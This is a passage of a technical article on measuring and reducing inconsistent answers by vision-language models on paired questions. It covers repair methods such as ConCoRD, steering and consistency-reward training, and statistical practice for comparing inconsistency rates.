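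Zhang and colleagues also report that in 77.7% of the consistent errors, the model gave an identical wrong answer every time, which they take as evidence of stable, reproducible preferences. However, the figure seems to follow from the scoring. If one of four multiple-choice answers differs, the score is 0.59, just below the threshold of 0.6, so a multiple-choice error counts as consistent only if all four answers match. The 77.7% is 942 errors, exactly the number of consistent errors on the three multiple-choice datasets. Because these errors already needed four matching answers, raising the threshold to 1 made little difference.

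Asking a second model may not solve the problem either. On a common set of 4,264 items, GPT-5.5 and Claude shared 159 consistent errors. If their failures had been independent, they would be expected to share about 45 errors of any kind.

### How far this applies to images

The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to visual questions. In a paired test, the share of wrong answers that belong to both-wrong pairs is WW / (WW + IC/2). For GPT-5 on the classic optical illusions, this share is 89%, and comparing the paired answers would miss all of these errors because the questions were opposite yes/no questions. For GPT-4o on the distance questions in All-Angles Bench, the share is only about an eighth. Checking for consistency would therefore catch most of GPT-4o's errors and very few of GPT-5's, mainly because the two tests used different kinds of questions.

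Evidence from ordinary pictures is more encouraging. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted, cropped, rotated and otherwise altered each picture in 27 ways, and also reworded the questions. Moving one picture of butterflies two pixels to the left changed a model's answer from "yes" to "no". Answers that stayed the same under these changes were far more likely to be right. The stability of small open models' answers also helped to predict which questions larger closed models would get right, presumably because some questions are hard for many models.

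Testing one extra version of a question finds only some of the unstable answers. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests of five open models, a single alteration to the picture changed 4% to 9% of answers on average, but 23% to 52% of questions had at least one changed answer across all the alterations. Repeating the same question with the unaltered picture would show how many answers change anyway, though they turned off random sampling, one source of such changes, for most of their runs.

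A model may misread the picture and still give the right final answer. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) checked the intermediate readings behind each answer from three small vision-language models. At least one reading was wrong on 76% to 84% of questions, but the models still reached the right final answer in 55% to 62% of those cases. An agreement filter that compares only final answers can't detect such misreadings.

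### What happens to accuracy when inconsistency disappears

Inconsistent pairs also look like an opportunity for repair, since the model has already produced the right answer once. Suppose a method removes all inconsistency from the 200-pair example and leaves the other pairs alone:

| How the inconsistent pairs are settled | CC | IC | WW | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 35% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
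| The right answer always wins | 65% | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| A coin toss decides | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| The wrong answer always wins | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

If a method picks the right answer in a share f of the inconsistent pairs, accuracy changes by IC × (f − 1/2), so the method must be right in more than half of them to raise it. Copying the primary question's answer to the other question in each pair would reduce inconsistency to zero and bring accuracy to 54%, the model's existing accuracy on the primary questions.

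### Training on logical implications

*Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency* tries to prevent inconsistency during training. It treats each question with its answer as a statement. "The horse is white" implies "the horse is not brown", so the first statement is sufficient for the second, and the second is necessary for the first. A model is inconsistent if it accepts the sufficient statement but rejects the necessary one. Rejecting the sufficient statement and accepting the necessary one isn't a contradiction, because a model that calls the white horse black can still correctly deny that it is brown. The definition therefore covers only one of the two inconsistent outcomes in a paired test, unless each statement implies the other.

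A language model trained on 2,000 hand-labeled examples finds the implications, and training adds a penalty for violating them. If the model gives the sufficient condition probability π₁ and the necessary condition probability π₂, the penalty is

−(1 − π₂) log(1 − π₁) − π₁ log π₂

With π₁ at 0.9 and π₂ at 0.1, the penalty is 4.14. It falls to 0.33 if π₂ rises to 0.9 or if π₁ drops to 0.1. When both statements are true, the penalty is therefore as low for two wrong answers as for two right ones. Only the ordinary training objective, which rewards accuracy, pushes the model toward the right ones.

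On everyday photographs, the method raised the consistency of LXMERT, a model from 2019, from 76.24% to 78.75%. Accuracy went from 75.10% to 75.17%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. If the method corrected many answers, it must have made about as many others wrong. It worked better on questions about retinal scans, where consistency rose from 89.95% to 95.78% and accuracy from 81.15% to 83.59%, so some of the repaired pairs probably became both correct.

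In a separate count for LXMERT, training corrected 4,553 of 5,771 inconsistencies and made 1,562 of 44,111 consistent pairs inconsistent. Consistency therefore rose from 88% to 94% in this count, which evidently covers a different set of pairs from the percentages above.

The paper also tested a crude repair that reverses the second answer in each contradictory pair. Consistency rose to 87.56%, much higher than with the new training, but accuracy fell to 65.82%. Giving the penalty too much weight during training also raised consistency and lowered accuracy, but by smaller amounts.

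### Correcting answers afterwards

ConCoRD, which Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, leaves the model as it is and revises its answers to a group of related questions. It has three steps:

1. The model gives its two most likely answers to each question, with their probabilities.
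2. A language model turns each answer into a statement, and another estimates which statements imply or contradict each other.
3. A solver picks one answer per question, balancing the original probabilities against the estimated relations.

For example, a model might give Tbilisi as its top answer for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The two statements contradict each other, so ConCoRD can switch the second answer to Kabul, the model's next choice. A setting controls how much weight the solver gives the model's original probabilities. At one extreme, the solver ignores them and looks only for consistent answers.

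Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on the sets of related visual questions that Ray and colleagues had published in 2019:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | All answers right before | All answers right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 65.6% | 70.6% | 36.0% | 40.9% |
| ViLT | 78.4% | 80.4% | 48.9% | 54.8% |

Both measures improved, so ConCoRD did more than turn partly right groups into entirely wrong ones. The study doesn't report how many groups were entirely wrong, so that share may also have changed. The improvement fits the arithmetic above. ConCoRD lets a confident answer override a less confident one, which picks the right answer more than half the time if confidence is a reasonable guide to accuracy.

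ConCoRD can't help if the right answer isn't among the model's top two. If the solver had chosen the right answer whenever it was in the top two, accuracy would have been 82.4% for LXMERT and 88.2% for ViLT. ConCoRD achieved about 30% of the possible gain for LXMERT and 20% for ViLT.

### Restoring the original answer

*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines answers that change after a barely visible alteration to the image, such as a slight change in exposure. It reports that such alterations flipped 9.6% of GPT-5.5's answers to science questions and 21.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's.

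Flip-direction steering changes a model's internal activations while it generates an answer. The method first compares the activations for pairs of original and altered images that led to different answers, and extracts eight main directions from the differences. Later, when the model answers a question about a new image, the method weakens the part of the activations that lies along these directions if the two most likely next words or word fragments have similar probabilities. This requires access to the model's internals, so the tests used two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

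For Qwen on science questions with altered exposure, steering restored 64.5% of the flipped answers. It kept 87.4% of the answers to original images and 87.9% of the answers that the alteration had left unchanged, and changed the rest. Across 18 combinations of model, dataset and alteration, it restored 43.7% to 67.3% of flipped answers.

Steering disturbs stable answers, so it helps only if flips are common. Based on the figures for Qwen, steering makes answers to altered images match the unsteered model's original answers more often only if the alteration flips more than about 16% of them. The reported flip rate on these questions is 47.6%, but the rate for any single altered image would be lower if that figure counts a flip in any of several attempts.

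"Restored" means returned to the model's original answer, whether or not that answer was right. A successful restoration moves a pair from IC to CC if the original answer was right, or from IC to WW if it was wrong and the altered image happened to produce the right one. Jung and colleagues don't claim higher accuracy, and their scores don't separate these cases. In the 200-pair example, perfect restoration would move 38 pairs to CC and 22 to WW, the same result as copying the answer to the primary question.

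### Rewarding consistency during training

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave an answer one point if it was right and half a point if it was consistent with the answer to an equivalent question. They rewarded consistency as well as accuracy partly because GPT-4.1 had written the training questions and answers, and many of those answers were wrong.

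They report the share of pairs with both answers right and the share with both right or both wrong, which is enough to calculate all three outcomes for the two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL they trained:

| Model | CC | IC | WW | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 32.8% | 46.7% | 20.6% | 56.1% |
| 7B, both rewards | 66.8% | 26.6% | 6.5% | 80.2% |
| 3B, before training | 33.2% | 55.6% | 11.2% | 61.0% |
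| 3B, consistency reward only | 61.7% | 32.9% | 5.4% | 78.2% |
| 3B, both rewards | 64.4% | 30.7% | 4.9% | 79.8% |

(The row for the untrained 3B model uses the average of its six category scores, because the printed average doesn't match them.)

The both-wrong share fell in every case, so the training did not just make errors consistent. It is less certain how much of the improvement comes from the consistency reward. When Jing and colleagues replaced the training questions with examples from another dataset, the 3B model answered both questions correctly in only 41.7% of pairs. The original questions therefore account for about 23 of the 31 points it gained. Jing and colleagues also lowered the weight of the consistency reward from 0.5 to 0.3, which reduced the score by about 4 points, but they did not test removing the reward entirely. Practice with similar questions may explain some of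 the rest, because an AI model also drafted most of the benchmark's questions, though people checked them.

Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Interrogation*, used no answer labels. They asked true/false questions about two objects in a room, such as whether one is to the left of the other. To make a second version of a question, they might mirror or crop the picture, swap the objects in the question, or replace "left" with "right". Each change either keeps the right answer or reverses it, so the model can earn a reward when its two answers match or differ as they should.

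| Model | Accuracy before | Trained on consistency | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.4% | 76.8% | 79.6% |

Accuracy would have fallen if pairs had only moved from inconsistent to both-wrong. When the researchers trained the 7B model on all four kinds of question together, it reached 83.8% accuracy using consistency without labels, and 86.5% with labels. Reversing a random 20% of the labels lowered the accuracy of training with labels to 82.6%, so consistency was the better signal when labels were that unreliable.

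Part of the gain may come from learning to answer in the required format, which the training also rewarded. The untrained model scored 0.1% on a separate counting task that gives partial credit for close answers, such as 75% for answering three when there are four chairs. It probably gave few readable answers.

The reward also misses errors that change along with the right answer. A model that reversed all its true/false answers would earn the same reward. Uscidda and colleagues started with models that were right more often than not, which may be why training strengthened the right answers. On a kind of question that a model usually gets wrong, the same reward could strengthen the wrong answers.

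Rewarding agreement alone is riskier still. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that training a model to match its own majority answer quickly made its answers more uniform but not more accurate, and favored consistent wrong answers. In a small text-only experiment in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a model trained to agree with itself on 64 ten-option questions ended up choosing the same letter for most of them.

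*Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) rewards accuracy as well as agreement. It assumes that faulty reasoning leads to varied answers when the model tries again. That assumption fails when the model repeats the same wrong answer, so the accuracy reward has to correct those errors. Uscidda and colleagues don't reward accuracy, but about half of their pairs require the answer to change, so a model that always answers "true" earns only about half of the consistency reward.

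## How should inconsistency rates be compared between models?

Suppose two models take the same paired test and get these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct (CC) | 60% | 20% |
| Inconsistent (IC) | 30% | 15% |
| Both wrong (WW) | 10% | 65% |
| Single-question accuracy | 75% | 27.5% |
| Error consistency (κ) | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Right answers with a wrong partner | 20% | 27% |
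| Wrong answers with a right partner | 60% | 10% |

Model B has half the inconsistency rate of Model A and a much higher κ. But A is far more accurate, and when it answers one question in a pair correctly, it is less likely than B to get the other wrong.

Someone choosing a model to answer questions about photographs should care most about accuracy and the CC share, and A is much better on both. The inconsistency rate measures how often getting a correct answer depends on which version of the question is asked. B's rate is low mainly because B often gets both versions wrong.

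κ compares each inconsistency rate with its independence baseline. B's baseline is 40%, far above its actual 15%, while A's is 37.5%, not far above its actual 30%. This is useful for studying how the errors arise, but it is no reason to prefer B.

The last two rows help someone decide whether to trust an answer they already have. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports similar rates for language models, measuring how often rewording a question turns a right answer wrong and how often it turns a wrong answer right. When A answers one version of a question wrong, it answers the other version correctly 60% of the time. For B the rate is only 10%, so asking a second question would rarely help.

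### Why one bar for "consistent" is not enough

Yeh and colleagues chart the share of inconsistent pairs against a single share that combines both-correct (CC) and both-wrong (WW) pairs. On such a chart, B would look more reliable than A, with 85% of its pairs consistent against A's 70%, even though most of B's consistent pairs are wrong and most of A's are right. The chart would also not change if a new release of B moved half of all pairs from both wrong to both correct.

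Real models with similar consistency rates can also differ in how often their matching answers are wrong, and a single bar showing consistency would hide this difference. On the questions about gold nanoparticles, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna without reasoning gave the same answer in all six formats 39% of the time, and the small model Qwen3.5-2B did so 40% of the time. But Luna gave the same wrong answer in all six formats on only 1% of questions, compared with 15% for Qwen.

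### How precise is a rate?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from all the questions that the tester could have asked. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For a rate p measured on n pairs, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

An inconsistency rate of 40% from 200 pairs has a 95% margin of error of 6.8 percentage points, giving a range of roughly 33% to 47%. The sample size in this calculation has to be the number of pairs. Using the 400 individual questions instead would shrink the margin to 4.8 points without adding any information. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

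The formula works badly for rates near zero. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol violated one of 53 mirrored pairs on the ideal route in ActSpace-Bench, and the formula gives an interval of −1.8% to 5.5%, although a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, which *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) uses for its accuracies, is 0.3% to 9.9%.

### Keeping pairs and scenes together

Both intervals assume that the pairs are independent, but All-Angles Bench has between 800 and 910 pairs from only 90 scenes, about nine or ten per scene. If a model misjudges where the cameras stand in one scene, it may fail several pairs for the same reason.

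If each scene has m pairs and outcomes within a scene have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the inconsistency rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the pairs were independent. With 200 pairs from 20 scenes and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large, and the margin of error grows from 6.8 points to 11.4. On three text benchmarks with groups of related questions, Miller found that allowing for the groups made standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times as large.

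A bootstrap accounts for related questions without a formula. *TRIAD* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one for a benchmark of 327 questions that each combine a text, an image and a sound clip. The questions form 86 groups of two to eight, and a model passes a group only if it answers every question in it correctly. To calculate an interval, they draw 86 groups at random, allowing repeats, and recompute the score from all the questions in the groups drawn. They repeat this 10,000 times and use the spread of the scores as the interval. Resampling individual questions would make the results look too precise, because questions in a group are related.

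If a paired test has several pairs per scene, the tester should draw whole scenes, each with all its pairs. Drawing questions separately would break up the pairs, which are needed to calculate the inconsistency rate.

Kang and colleagues also state that differences of three points or more in group accuracy are statistically significant. This is hard to believe with 86 groups, because three points is less than three groups. Even if the better model passed three groups that the other failed, and failed none that the other passed, a standard exact test would give a p-value of 0.25. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good. The better model would need six such groups, or 7 points, to bring the p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, even before correcting for the number of models compared.

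The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has a group accuracy of 71.2%, which also doesn't match any whole number of groups out of 86. Getting 61 groups right would give 70.9%, and 62 would give 72.1%. Readers could resolve such discrepancies more easily if papers published counts as well as percentages.

### How much of a gap comes from accuracy?

TRIAD also shows why a comparison needs a baseline. These are averages over the 14 models tested, with a last row calculated from the first:

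| Questions per group | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-question accuracy | 70.5% | 70.1% | 69.6% | 68.0% |
| Groups entirely right | 51.8% | 38.7% | 27.3% | 8.9% |
| Expected if errors were independent | 49.7% | 34.4% | 23.5% | 4.6% |

Independent errors would produce almost the same steep fall in the second row, which Kang and colleagues interpret as a failure to apply the same rule consistently across a group. The models did slightly better than independent errors would predict, and part of that difference comes from averaging over models of unequal strength.

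Comparisons between models and people should also account for single-question accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro trails people by 4.7 points on single questions (90.4% against 95.1%) and by 20.4 points on groups (71.2% against 91.6%). If errors were independent, these single-question accuracies would give group accuracies of about 69% and 83% for the benchmark's mix of group sizes. The difference in single-question accuracy therefore accounts for about 14 of the 20 points. The rest may reflect greater consistency in people, but they answered only 100 of the questions, while the model answered all 327.

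### Is one version harder?

In the 200-pair example, the model got only the primary question right in 38 pairs and only the paired question right in 22. McNemar's test checks whether such a split is more uneven than chance would explain. The test uses only the two counts in which the outcomes differ (*C2-Faith*, 2026), because pairs with both answers right or both wrong favor neither question.

If the versions were equally hard, each inconsistent pair would be like a coin toss, and we would expect a split of about 30 to 30. The test statistic is

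χ² = (38 − 22)² / (38 + 22) = 4.27

which gives a p-value of about 0.04. This is some evidence that the paired questions are harder, but it is weak. A common correction, used in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) when there are enough differing outcomes, subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. That lowers the statistic to 3.75 and raises the p-value to 0.053. The exact version of the test, based directly on coin tosses, gives about 0.052. The result therefore falls on either side of 0.05 depending on the version of the test, which the tester should choose before seeing the data.

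Reporting the size of the difference is more informative. The model was 8 points less accurate on the paired questions, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 15.5 points, so the difference could be negligible or quite large.

#### A high rate can pass the test

McNemar's test doesn't show whether the inconsistency rate is high, because its formula doesn't include the total number of pairs. A split of 38 to 22 gives the same p-value whether there are 60 pairs in total or 10,000.

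Zeng, Oiao and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, asked small open models the same yes/no questions in two formats. In the first, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the words "yes" and "no". In the second, the prompt listed "A. yes" and "B. no", and they compared the probabilities of the letters. On 104 questions about charts, SmolVLM-500M went from right to wrong on 39 and from wrong to right on 40 when the format changed from the first to the second.

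If the two formats are treated as a pair, the inconsistency rate is 76%, well above the 50% that independent errors would give. But McNemar's statistic is only (40 − 39)²/79 = 0.01 (p = 0.91). The two formats were about equally hard, but the model's answers were highly unstable between them.

A low inconsistency rate can also come with a small p-value. If a model answers only the primary question correctly in 12 of 1,000 pairs, and only the paired question correctly in none, the inconsistency rate is 1.2% and the p-value is below 0.001.

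A tester can compare a rate with the independence baseline using a significance test for κ from Klein and colleagues. The test simulates many pairs of independent observers with accuracies close to the measured ones, then counts how often their κ is as extreme as the measured κ. The κ of 0.40 in the 200-pair example is more than five standard errors above zero, so the model's errors on the two versions are almost certainly related.

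### Comparing two models on the same pairs

When two models answer the same pairs, McNemar's test can compare their inconsistency rates. The test uses the pairs on which only one of the models is inconsistent. Suppose one model is inconsistent on 60 of 200 pairs, another on 40, and both on 25. The first model alone is then inconsistent on 35 pairs and the second alone on 15. This gives χ² = (35 − 15)²/(35 + 15) = 8 and a p-value of about 0.005.

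The difference is 10 points, with a margin of 6.8. The margin would be 8.4 if the tester ignored the overlap and treated the results as two separate samples. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it requires results for each question but no extra questions. Because the margin depends on the overlap, a separate interval for each model is not enough to judge a difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise says that a single error bar per model on a leaderboard can't in general work for every comparison.

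Comparing many models also makes chance findings more likely. *C2-Faith* corrects for this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With six models, there are 15 pairwise comparisons, so the threshold would fall from 0.05 to 0.0033, and the 10-point difference above would no longer be significant.

The share of right answers whose paired answer is wrong needs a different comparison method, because each model has its own set of right answers. For rates of this kind, *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* switches from McNemar's test to Fisher's exact test, which compares separate groups. In paired-question testing, Fisher's test suits a rate based only on answers to the primary questions. If the rate counts right answers to either question, each both-correct pair contributes two right answers that aren't independent, so it is better to resample whole pairs. With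 200 pairs, the 7-point difference between 20% for Model A and 27% for Model B would have a margin of error of about 11 points if the two results were independent, so it could easily be chance.

Differences in κ are at least as uncertain as differences in inconsistency rates. Klein and colleagues reanalyzed published comparisons between vision models and people and found that many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

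Comparing inconsistency rates assumes that the models answered the same pairs. In *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests medical models on reworded questions, GPT-5-mini changed 19.3% of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 22.8%. Both figures come from the 500 hardest questions, chosen because many models had changed their answers on them, so they can't be compared with rates for models that answered the full set.

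### Settings that change the rate

#### Temperature

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across a set of true/false questions. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, but its average accuracy stays at 50%.

If each of these questions were paired with an equally hard one, the inconsistency rate would be 33% at the original temperature and 0% at temperature zero. The tester should therefore use the same temperature for every model, preferably the temperature people will use in practice. Asking each version of a question several times reduces noise without changing the model's behavior.

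#### Answer format and extraction

The answer format can affect some models far more than others. On 500 questions about whether an object appears in a photograph, Zeng and colleagues found that switching from word answers to letter answers changed whether SmolVLM-256M was right on 342 questions and whether Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right on 33. Swapping which letter meant "yes" and which meant "no" changed 401 of SmolVLM's 500 answers and 7 of Qwen's 487. A ranking of these models by inconsistency could therefore depend mostly on the format the tester picked.

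Programs that extract answers from longer replies can also fail more often for some models or languages than for others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on one text benchmark a simple program failed on 97.6% of replies from EuroLLM-1.7B and on none from EuroLLM-9B. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), extraction failed on 98% of Gemma-3-4B's Korean replies and 13% of its English ones. If each English question were paired with its Korean version, nearly every correct English answer would be paired with a Korean answer marked wrong, whatever the model had answered in Korean. An improved program brought the failure rate below 15% for every model.

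#### Graders

Open-ended answers need a grader, usually another model. Changing the grader in *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a visual question benchmark, moved accuracy by at most 2.4 points and didn't affect the ranking of the four models. In TRIAD, however, GPT-5.1 accepted 24.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's open-ended answers, while Claude 4.5 accepted 12.7%. The HallusionBench results showed that changing the grader can affect the inconsistency rate more than the accuracy.

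Adding more questions doesn't solve this problem, because the same grader judges them all. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors that ignored the choice of grader and prompt were 53% to 70% too small in two applications, so the true margins of error were about two to three times as wide.

#### Refusals and failed requests

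*VISTA-Bench* (2026) counts refusals, unreadable replies and server error messages as wrong, so a dropped connection can create an inconsistent pair. Testers should rerun failed requests and score refusals the same way for every model.

#### Pooled tasks

Differences in difficulty alone can raise κ, so pooling an easy task with a hard one can be misleading. Suppose a model's errors on the two versions are independent within each task:

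| | Accuracy | IC | Independence baseline | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 90% | 18% | 18% | 0 |
| Hard task | 30% | 42% | 42% | 0 |
| Both tasks, in equal numbers | 60% | 30% | 48% | 0.375 |

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the expected agreement separately for each type of task.

### What to publish

A reader can make most of these comparisons if the published results include:

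- **All four cells for each task,** as counts: both right, only the primary right, only the paired right, and both wrong.
- **The number of pairs and scenes,** along with any pairs dropped because of refusals or unreadable answers.
- **The independence baseline** for each task, and the rate for guessing.
- **The repeat-test rate** for both versions, at the temperature and reasoning setting used in the main test.
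- **The human inconsistency rate** on the same pairs.
- **95% intervals** that keep pairs and scenes together, including intervals for the differences between models.
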